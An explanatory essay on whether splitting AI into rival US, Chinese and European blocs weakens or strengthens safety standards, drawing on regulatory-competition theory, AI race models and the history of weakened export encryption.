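# Does fragmentation into rival technology blocs make AI safety standards weaker or stronger?

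## The question and the two opposing predictions

The United States, China and the European Union increasingly build, test and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) separately. Governments and researchers disagree about how this affects AI safety standards, the requirements for preventing harm from AI systems. Some expect weaker standards, because each side will relax its requirements for fear of falling behind. Others expect stronger ones, because separate regulators will catch each other's mistakes, compete to be trusted and copy what works. Since at least the 1990s, trade scholars have argued over whether competition between governments weakens or strengthens regulation more generally, drawing much of their evidence from rules on car exhaust, chemicals and food.

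A technology bloc is a group of states and firms that share suppliers, rules and technical standards and restrict exchange with a rival group. One example is the United States and its partners in Pax Silica, a US-led group for strengthening AI supply chains. Fragmentation is the splitting of one market, rule system or research community into separate blocs. For example, *How the United States Became a Regulatory Laggard* (Vogel, 2013) reports that 5 percent of processed food in Europe contained genetically modified ingredients, compared with 70 percent in the United States, partly because Europe had stricter approval procedures. A safety standard is any requirement meant to prevent harm, whether a law, a technical specification, a test method or a company's own commitment. One example is California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to report critical safety incidents, such as theft of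 a model's parameters.

### How far AI had split by December 2026

The split was deepest in chips. In November 2026 the US tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had already stopped selling AI chips to China, although the US had approved the sales. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays, and Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, described a harder Chinese push for self-reliance. Models moved between the blocs more easily. Chinese developers had trained their own models on the outputs of leading American ones, which American laboratories moved to block in November, according to the commentator Parekh's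 *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026). China, in turn, offered the world cheap open-source systems. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, concluded that governments can restrict hardware but that software crosses borders too easily for the blocs to separate completely.

Rules had diverged less clearly. The EU had passed the most comprehensive AI law, the AI Act, and then postponed its duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Yet South Korea, China and the drafters of a bill in the US Congress had all chosen a similar threshold for identifying the most powerful models, around 10²⁶ operations of training computation, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). International bodies had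 multiplied, and some governments joined both the American initiative, Pax Silica, and its China-inspired rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan's AI minister signed up to the Chinese initiative three weeks after a trip to Washington to join the American one, according to Chan and Tang's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn between them* (2026). An older forum, the international network of AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that test advanced models), was renamed in December 2025.

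### Four meanings of "weaker" and "stronger"

People who say that a split weakens safety standards may be referring to any of four things: strictness (what a standard demands), checking (how hard people other than those who wrote it have tried to find out whether it works), compliance (whether firms and officials obey it), or reach (how much of the world it covers).

Strictness and reach often move in opposite directions, because a rule that many governments must agree on tends to be mild. Jonathan Golub found this inside the EU, in research that Vogel and Kagan (2002) summarised in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*. When member states agreed on common pollution limits for factories, they often just wrote down what most of them were already doing, so the limits applied widely but required little change. By contrast, the EU kept tightening its rules on genetically modified crops without American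 consent, and much of the world did not follow them.

Compliance can fall even if the rules stay equally strict. Gareth Porter argued that rapidly industrialising countries keep their environmental laws but hesitate to enforce them, for fear of losing business to other poor countries, though Vogel and Kagan noted that he offered no systematic evidence. Fragmentation could also improve or weaken the checking of products. A second bloc that examines a product from scratch may find a fault the first one missed. But if researchers in one bloc lose access to the other's designs, fewer people will examine each design.

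### The race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, each side lowers its standard because it fears falling behind a rival with a lower one. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who rejects the theory, described its classic form in Cato Unbound (2007). In this version, capital moves freely across borders to wherever it earns most. Strict labour or environmental rules raise production costs, so investors move to countries with laxer ones. Governments that want the investment and tax revenue then cut their own rules, until standards reach the lowest common denominator. Scholars took the idea from American company law. A firm can get its charter in any state and do business in all of them, so states loosened their chartering rules to attract the revenue, and Delaware was the most successful.

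Tshilidzi Marwala made a similar prediction for AI in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026). He argued that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to another, and that avoiding safety rules can become a competitive advantage.

Most scholars who looked for such races found little sign of them. In the studies that Vogel and Kagan reviewed, environmental rules had little effect on where firms located, and compliance cost fairly little. Air quality improved in major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States during decades of economic opening, although the theory implied that it should have worsened. Vogel and Kagan acknowledge a gap in this evidence. A government may tighten its rules but still stop short of what its citizens want because it worries about competitiveness, and it is hard to measure how much stricter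 the rules would otherwise have been.

Rivalry between blocs also differs from the classic story because export controls and bans make it harder for firms to leave one bloc for the other, which weakens their threat to leave. But the fear of falling behind does not depend on firms leaving. It may even grow, since a government that loses a technological race may expect to lose security as well as investment. Evidence about factories has little bearing on that fear, which formal models of rivalry address more directly.

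### Competition that pushes standards up

Regulatory competition is rivalry between jurisdictions over whose rules attract firms, buyers or imitators, and it can raise standards as well as lower them. David Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* describes one way it can raise them. When a large, rich market adopts a strict product rule, foreign firms redesign their products to sell there. They would then rather make one version for everyone, and they want their competitors at home to bear the same cost, so they lobby their own governments for the strict rule. Vogel named this the California effect, after the state whose exhaust limits prompted other American states to tighten theirs.

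Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, tested the idea on car emission limits worldwide. Only the United States and Japan had adopted comprehensive limits by 1976. By 2000, 46 countries had them, and by 2009, 67 did, including 36 developing countries, though no international agreement required it. Adoption followed car exports. Germany and Britain, both large car exporters, proposed that Europe adopt the American limits. France, which sold few cars in the United States, vetoed the plan, and Europe wrote milder limits of its own. In China, Saikawa's interviewees said, carmakers that already had the technology lobbied for the European limits, and the government adopted them in 2000 despite strong opposition from other domestic firms.

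Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) found a similar pattern in labour rights, where what mattered was "not how much a country trades, but with whom". Division into blocs could therefore strengthen or weaken standards, because a country comes under pressure to raise its standards when it shifts trade towards a stricter partner and escapes that pressure when it shifts trade away.

The California effect is much weaker for rules about how a firm makes something. An importing country can't tell steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made in a clean one, so it has little influence over which furnace is used. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined overall spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. The effect may also be weak for AI, because many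 safety standards concern the developer's conduct, such as how it tests a model before release, protects the parameters from theft or reports accidents. A foreign customer can learn very little about that conduct from the model's answers.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford took the argument to the global level. The Brussels effect, which Bradford (2012) introduced in *The Brussels Effect*, is the spread of a strict rule beyond its territory because firms find it cheaper to follow one rule everywhere. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, listed five conditions for it:

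- the jurisdiction has a large market;
- its agencies can write rules and punish firms that break them;
- its politics favour strict rules;
- the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than to mobile capital;
- firms cannot cheaply run one version for the strict market and another for the rest.

Dow Chemical, for instance, made its entire production comply with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold the product. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect, and it does not require any other government to change its law. The de jure effect comes later, if exporters persuade their own legislators to copy the rule.

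The last condition on the list is the one most likely to fail for AI. Film distributors gave DVDs different region codes, so they didn't need one global policy. Bradford expected internet companies to find ways to separate their markets too. An AI developer can already withhold a feature in one country or offer a different model there. Where that is cheap, the company has to follow a strict rule only in the market that imposes it.

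### When neither side gives way

Drezner predicts neither race. In Drezner's account, governments with large markets write the world's rules, and they agree on common ones only when they gain more from coordinating than they lose by changing their existing rules. They lose a lot where farmers, manufacturers or consumer groups have a stake in the existing rule and cannot easily switch. If the great powers still disagree, each keeps its own standard and recruits allies for it. Drezner's main example is genetically modified crops. The United States and the EU each promoted their own rules abroad, other countries split between them, and neither power measurably changed what the other wanted. Governments may also agree on what Drezner calls a sham standard, an international text too vague to enforce. Drezner's example is the regulation of internet content.

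Bradford disagrees, arguing that if the five conditions hold, rival standards should not arise even between equal powers, because "the more stringent regulator prevails". Bradford also cites genetically modified crops, noting that some American farmers grow only EU-approved varieties because separate fields, storage and transport cost too much. Both observations can be true, since one is about what certain exporters do and the other about what governments require. But the gap between 5 and 70 percent in processed food suggests that the rival standards mattered more in this case. In a review of *All Politics Is Global*, Bach (2007) pointed out a weakness in Drezner's theory, which is that it rests on few cases, all of them still unfolding at the time. Bach also noted that the theory implies agreement becomes less likely as China and India grow and the world has more than two large markets.

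### Four questions to ask of each case

The theories disagree partly because they assume different circumstances. Four questions bring those circumstances out.

1. Can outsiders inspect the standard? Rivals can correct or copy only what they can see. Peter Swire, whose work Vogel and Kagan discuss, pointed to a demonstration effect: once producers meet a strict rule in one place, everyone else learns that it is feasible at a reasonable cost. That can work without any trade between the blocs, but hardly in secret. Secrecy also leaves each side guessing how many corners the other is cutting.

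2. Can products still cross between blocs? The California and Brussels effects both depend on exporters. The EU's rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did. They made almost no difference to American ones, which sold virtually no cars in Europe.

3. Does a failure harm only the side that chose the weak standard? Beth Simmons compared several kinds of financial regulation in Vogel and Kagan's volume. Lax money-laundering rules abroad hurt the main financial centres, so those centres pushed international institutions to make other countries tighten up. Where securities regulators failed to share information, the main centres suffered no such harm and other countries had no reason to imitate them, so national practices went on differing. When the damage stays at home, a rival can also learn from an accident without paying for it.

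4. Did the rivals change their standards because of each other, or for domestic reasons? From about 1960 to 1990 American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than those of other countries, and after that the EU overtook them on many fronts. It would be easy to read this as a race. Vogel traced it mostly to politics at home: European voters demanded more protection, American parties polarised over regulation, and American agencies came to need much stronger proof of harm before they could act. To show that rivalry moved a standard, one needs some trace of it in the decision itself, such as lobbying by exporters or officials who cite the rival's rule as their reason.

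## What simple models of rivalry predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how the fear of falling behind can lower safety. Several teams, which could be companies, countries or whole technology blocs, race to build the first powerful AI system. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

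Enmity, written e, measures how much a team dislikes a safe win by its rival. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. So e is the loss from a rival's safe win divided by the loss from a disaster. A state that thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as a rival's safe win has an enmity of 0.1.

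### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as careful as possible, because more care raises s, the probability that its AI works. But if it is too careful, the follower can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Comparing the follower's two options, overtaking and staying behind, shows how careful the leader can be.

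1. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e when the leader's AI works and 0 when it fails. On average it gets (1 − e)s.
2. To win, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − d, which is also its average payoff.
3. Overtaking pays when s − d > (1 − e)s. That simplifies to es > d, or s > d/e.

The leader can therefore hold its safety at d/e, or at 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, with only the brief explanation that, at that level, winning would not be worth the extra risk to the follower. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds the follower's choice, which is (1 − e) times the leader's safety. Unless the leader is at full safety, this makes the two scores equal, so the leader would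 lose if it raised its safety any further.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The maximum rises to 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5, and to full safety at an enmity of 0.2. If the leader tried 0.6 at an enmity of 0.5, the follower would get 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

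Because safety depends on the ratio of the lead to the enmity, a policy that raises both may not make AI safer. If export controls doubled both America's lead over China and the enmity between them, the formula would give the same level of safety. (The US claim that a lead makes talks possible is a separate argument.) A larger lead may even raise the risk between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In that paper, a moderately hostile follower avoids risky technology unless it catches up.

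People in an experiment behaved somewhat like the follower in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. Players did choose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance and only one of its two versions found a statistically significant effect.

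### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two teams tend to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information can also make it more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to a race with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that vary evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
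|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that sees a rival close behind knows that cutting corners could change the result, while a team that knows no one's capability can't tell. There are exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make a race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many others.

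In newer models, too, more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and the industry puts more into speed when it has more firms. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that each lab races harder when it has more rivals, provided that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same. These results concern the number of competitors, which does not change when the same firms are split into two blocs. In these models, a split would matter mainly if it made the blocs more hostile or hid their work from each other.

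Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify the finding about information by adding luck. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but in theirs a lower score sometimes does. Decisiveness, written m, is how much the scores matter. If one state's score is higher by g, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−mg)). An advantage of 0.1 gives it about a 52 percent chance at m = 1, 73 percent at m = 10 and more than 99 percent at m = 50. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, the race was safer when both states knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own, as long as m was below about 6. A weak state that knows its rival's capabilities can see that it is far behind and compete less. Knowing each other's capabilities becomes dangerous when two states are close and a tiny advantage decides the winner.

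Decisiveness can also change during a race. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on fission. As success became more certain, American scientists began to conceal their work. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits the model only loosely, because it concerns how many missiles the United States built rather than how carefully it built them.

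Secrecy looks even worse if rivals can respond to each other during the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. If the risk of disaster is low, they race forever. If it is high enough, the firm in front pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, and two firms that are level can pause together. Hiding capabilities makes pausing harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so information cannot help anyone enforce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's model is therefore a better guide to blocs that watch each other for years.

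Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so all of them would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and they have more reason for secrecy if publishing also helps a foreign rival.

### The pull of a strict market

These race models leave out customers and the regulators who control access to them, both of which can push safety upwards. The Brussels effect can be reduced to a comparison of two costs. As an illustration, take a firm that sells in one market with strict rules and another with lax rules. It can sell the strict version in both, or make a second version for the lax market. Let V be the yearly cost of having two versions instead of one, and let A be the yearly cost of applying the strict rules in the lax market, including lost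 sales. The firm keeps the strict version everywhere if

V > A.

Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year in the strict market before paying $30 million to comply with its rules. Making two versions of its product would cost $20 million, while selling the strict version in the lax market would cost $12 million. The firm stays in the strict market because it still profits there, and it sells the strict version everywhere because that saves $8 million. If the lax market grew until selling the strict version there cost $35 million, the firm would make two versions.

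If an export ban shuts the firm out of the strict market, the firm needs only one version, so V falls to zero. The strict version still costs an extra $12 million, so the firm drops it. Fragmentation therefore removes the incentive to meet the strict standard for firms that it shuts out of the strict market, but not for firms that still sell in both markets.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, explain that closing a market can also protect its rules. They describe a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, in which firms exploit differences between countries' rules, and regulatory fragmentation. A country that admits products made under laxer rules risks arbitrage, but if it shuts them out, it loses influence over the firms that make them. Lancieri et al. expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, and conflicting interests to push countries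 towards isolation. In terms of the inequality, the pull of strict rules would survive within a club but weaken between clubs.

For AI, much depends on how easily a company can switch off safeguards by region. Safeguards that block particular outputs seem easy to vary. In January 2026, after Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot Grok over sexualised images, its developer xAI said it would stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", DW reported. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that a free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis the next morning. Websites also vary their services by region. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) found that 28 percent of 525 popular sites showed cookie banners in every country studied, while many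 others showed them mainly in the EU.

Companies can also adapt the model itself. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI was building a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates that would follow local speech restrictions. But OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists "red-line principles" for all countries, including a ban on helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. These principles are a promise by the company, and they don't show how much a regional exception would cost.

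Pre-release tests are harder to split by region. If a company sells the same model in both markets, a test it runs for the strict regulator also covers the lax market at no extra cost, so A is close to zero. A strict market may therefore have more influence over testing than over what a chatbot refuses to do, if its regulator can check whether the company ran the tests.

### How much depends on the assumptions

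The formula d/e assumes that a disaster hurts everyone. Suppose instead that a failed AI harms only the team that built it, and that the follower gets 1 − e whenever the leader finishes first. Overtaking then benefits the follower only if s − d > 1 − e, so the leader can hold its safety at 1 − e + d, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can hold its safety at 0.7, compared with 0.4 when harm is shared. Shared harm makes the race more dangerous because the follower can't escape the leader's mistakes by staying behind. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, made the same point about AI firms in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026). A catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, Dziuda said, "so, they may as well participate".

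*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that the risk of a shared catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision. In the 2013 model, only part of that risk cancels out. The follower faces the leader's risk of 1 − s whatever it does, but overtaking adds d to that risk, so a follower that fears disaster enough will not overtake.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) suggests that states may reason the same way about a moratorium on superintelligence. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If two states consider the catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, each may pause, but only if it trusts the other to do so. If they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race, especially when neither is far ahead. In a fourth case,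 the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it. The outcome depends on how governments perceive the danger, so evidence that changes their minds could end a race even if the technology stayed the same.

AI development has not yet looked like a race with a single winner. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and developers typically stayed in that group for only a few months. If second place is worth nearly as much as first, enmity is low and developers have less reason to cut corners on safety. That could change if the leader's models helped it build better ones faster than anyone else could, a possibility raised in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026).

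In one model, the first company to release a product gets a larger share of the market, but not all of it. Each of two companies can release an AI system immediately or test it for longer, and an early release reveals whether the system is safe. The companies are more likely to rush when their technologies are alike. If both systems are probably safe, a company that waits will probably face a successful rival with the larger share. But if testing reveals little, a company may prefer to let its rival go first and learn from the result. Fragmentation could reduce the pressure to rush if it led blocs to build different kinds of AI, although each bloc would then learn less from the other's releases.

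The 2013 model also treats safety as a single choice, whereas developers decide separately how fast to go and how much effort to put into precautions. Gan studies a scenario in which three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At racing speed, this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Raising every lab's share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance to about 54 percent. A speed limit shared by all the labs stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down less, and much of the benefit is lost. The percentages depend on assumptions taken from a scenario and are not forecasts, but they suggest that two blocs could have demanding rules on safety research and still race dangerously.

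Finally, safety does not always reduce performance as much as the 2013 model assumes. Suppose that full safety lowers a team's score by k instead of 1. To make up a gap of d, the follower must cut its safety by d/k, so the leader can maintain a safety level of d/(ke). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 when k is 1 to 0.4 when k is 0.5, and reaches full safety when k is 0.2. Some precautions may even make a product more useful, for example by making it more reliable, and a rival gains nothing by leaving those out.

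## Weakened encryption for export, 1990s to 2023

Strong encryption makes software more useful to buyers, so software companies had good reason to offer it everywhere. In the 1990s the US government stopped them because it wanted its police and intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign communications. So American companies made two versions of the same program, a strong one for customers at home and a deliberately weak one for export.

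### How weak the export versions were

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros (bits). Someone without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer testing a million keys a second would need about 13 days to try them all, compared with about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key and around 10²⁵ years for a 128-bit key.

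Before 1996, the US Munitions List included encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The export versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer therefore used 40-bit keys. In late 1996 the government moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports with keys of up to 56 bits. In return, manufacturers had to submit plans for products that would let someone other than the user recover the key.

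A separate limit applied to RSA, a method that browsers and servers use to agree on a key. RSA relies on a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can break the encryption. Finding them is much faster than trying every possible key, so RSA needs far longer numbers. Export versions could use numbers of at most 512 bits, or about 155 digits. Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, and by 2015 they could do it within hours on rented computers.

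### How the weak version came home

A website that wanted foreign visitors had to work with their weaker browsers. SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols for secure web connections, therefore included weak export modes alongside the strong ones. When a browser connects, it sends a list of the modes it supports, and the server picks one. If both support strong encryption, they should always end up using it. The export modes lost their purpose when the US government relaxed its export controls in 2000, but many servers still accepted them 15 years later.

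In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could use these old modes against a modern browser. The first attack, FREAK, has four steps:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA. An attacker on the network between browser and server changes the request to export RSA.
2. The server still supports export RSA, so it replies with a 512-bit key.
3. The browser should reject this key, because it never asked for a weak one. A bug makes it accept.
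4. The attacker factors the 512-bit number and can then read and alter the traffic.

Many servers reused the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break the key and then intercept connections. Internet-wide scans suggested that more than 25 percent of secure web (HTTPS) servers still accepted export RSA. The bug affected most mobile browsers and most desktop browsers.

Logjam followed two months later. It was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues traced it to the TLS protocol itself. A server signs part of its reply to prove its identity, but the signed part does not indicate whether the server chose the normal or the export mode, so an attacker can switch the two without invalidating the signature. In scans from March 2015, 8.4 percent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular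 domains accepted export Diffie-Hellman.

Logjam took little computation because so many servers used the same prime numbers. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime that need not be secret, and two 512-bit primes accounted for 92 percent of the vulnerable sites. After a week of computation on one prime, the researchers could break any connection that used it in about a minute. The Apache web server included the more popular of the two from 2005, five years after the export controls had eased. Sharing a standard can be dangerous even when the standard is stronger. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government could do the same computation for a 1,024-bit prime, and that doing so for a single prime would let it eavesdrop on 18 percent of popular HTTPS sites.

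Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) described a third attack, DROWN, which used export ciphers in a protocol obsolete since the 1990s to decrypt modern connections. They estimated that 33 percent of HTTPS servers were vulnerable, partly because many servers used the same key for old and new protocols.

These percentages count servers open to attack, and nobody knows how many attacks took place. The scans were worldwide and give no separate figure for American servers. But they show that having the strong version was not enough to protect people. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, concluded that the export rules had weakened protocol design so much that they directly harmed users of modern cryptography.

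### European ciphers that were weaker than they looked

Anyone could find out that an exported American browser used 40-bit keys. In Europe, the designers of two widely used ciphers hid the weakness.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt mobile internet traffic between phones and base stations. It has a 64-bit key, but Beierle, Derbez and colleagues showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021) that breaking it takes only about as much work as trying every 40-bit key. The cipher uses the key to fill three registers, which are small stores of bits. Two of these registers hold 64 bits between them, but because of how the cipher fills them, they can start in only 2⁴⁰ of the 2⁶⁴ possible states. The researchers varied the design at random a million times and never found aVersion nearly as weak, which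 suggests that the designers weakened it on purpose.

ETSI asked for a "generally exportable" cipher without specifying a maximum strength. It later acknowledged that export rules had limited GEA-1, according to XDA Developers' *Report insinuates that early mobile data networks were deliberately backdoored*. A cipher for all of Europe had to satisfy every country's export rules, so the most restrictive country may have set the strength for everyone. That country may have been France, where a 1998 decree relaxed the rules for ciphers that took no more than 2⁴⁰ trials to break. But the decree had a separate exemption for civilian mobile phones, so the match with GEA-1's strength may be a coincidence. ETSI produced the stronger GEA-2 about a year after GEA-1, once governments had eased the controls.

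TEA1 was weaker still. It is a cipher in TETRA, an ETSI radio standard used by police forces, railways, pipelines and power companies around the world. European emergency services have their own cipher, TEA2, while TEA1 is for general use. ETSI kept both secret. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted them from a Motorola radio and found that someone had deliberately weakened TEA1 so that it reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits.

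| Cipher | Advertised key | Effective key | Time to try every key at a million a second: advertised | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | 64 bits | 40 bits | 585,000 years | 13 days |
| TEA1 | 80 bits | 32 bits | 38 billion years | 72 minutes |

In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, told Zetter that a cipher with the full 80 bits "wouldn't be exportable". Manufacturers knew about the reduction to 32 bits but had signed confidentiality agreements, and customers generally did not know. ETSI denies that this was a backdoor and maintains that 32 bits was appropriate in the late 1990s. According to the Crypto Museum, the researchers responded by running their cracking tool on a 1998 laptop.

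At least one foreign government seems to have known more about the encryption than the customers did. A leaked American cable from 2006 about Italian TETRA radios for Iran described their encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). The weak cipher also affected buyers in Europe. A European power company could not use TEA2, because ETSI licensed it mainly to emergency services, so the export cipher was its main option. The successor to TEA1 is stronger but has an effective key of only 56 bits, according to *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*.

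### Competition from stronger foreign products

While the American controls lasted, they created an opportunity for foreign companies. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES, the 56-bit American standard.

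Foreign companies advertised stronger encryption than exported American products offered. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and "no backdoors". The British company JCP called exported American tools "crippled". Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold software that added 128-bit encryption to 40-bit browsers. The German company Brokat, founded in 1994, entered the business by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market. In India, a defence research agency warned in January 1999 that American export products were too weak to rely on, and officials considered making banks buy Indian security software.

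Part of the survey's funding came from Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls. The survey counted products rather than sales, so a program with a handful of users counted the same as a market leader. A government study in 1996 had found that American software still dominated world markets. Even so, a buyer who wanted strong encryption in 1999 could get it without an American supplier, which made the controls less useful to the agencies they were meant to help.

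According to the same 1996 study, customers could not determine how strong a product was, so they sometimes chose foreign products that only looked stronger, including some that were less secure than claimed. Advertised key lengths could be misleading, as they were for GEA-1 and TEA1. A buyer who compared only advertised key lengths would have preferred TEA1 to a 40-bit American product, although TEA1 was 256 times easier to break by trying every key.

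### A race to the bottom, or a policy of weakening others?

Washington kept strong encryption at home and weakened what foreigners could buy, so the American controls were not a race to the bottom. ETSI accepted weaker ciphers to sell abroad, which looks a little more like a race. But the pressure to weaken encryption came from governments that restricted exports. Foreign buyers wanted more security, and so did ETSI, if Murgatroyd's account is right.

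Competition between suppliers raised the standard, and it could do so because governments had not agreed on equally strict controls. The 1996 study found that all the major producing countries restricted encryption exports to some extent. If all of them had enforced the same 40-bit limit, Brokat and Cybernetica would have had nothing stronger to offer, and the standard could have stayed low. This result may not apply to every safety standard, because people who buy encryption are paying for their own protection, whereas many AI precautions mainly protect people other than the customer.

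Openness did not guarantee that flaws would be found quickly. Anyone could read the TLS 1.0 specification from 1999, but FREAK and Logjam became known only in 2015. Openness helped more with repairs, because researchers could scan the internet to see which servers remained vulnerable. Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1 percent of servers still supported export Diffie-Hellman. Secrecy made compliance harder to check. ETSI banned GEA-1 from mobile phones in 2013, yet Beierle and colleagues found it in all six phones they tested from 2016 to 2018 models. Certification tests for the ban became available only in January 2021, after the researchers had reported the problem.

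On the second question, products crossed borders easily, with good and bad effects. Foreign suppliers could compete with American ones, and Brokat had enough American customers to justify an office in the United States. But American servers also had to support the weak modes to communicate across borders. A ban on sales, such as the present US controls on advanced AI chips, does not by itself force the side with the stronger technology to support a weak version.

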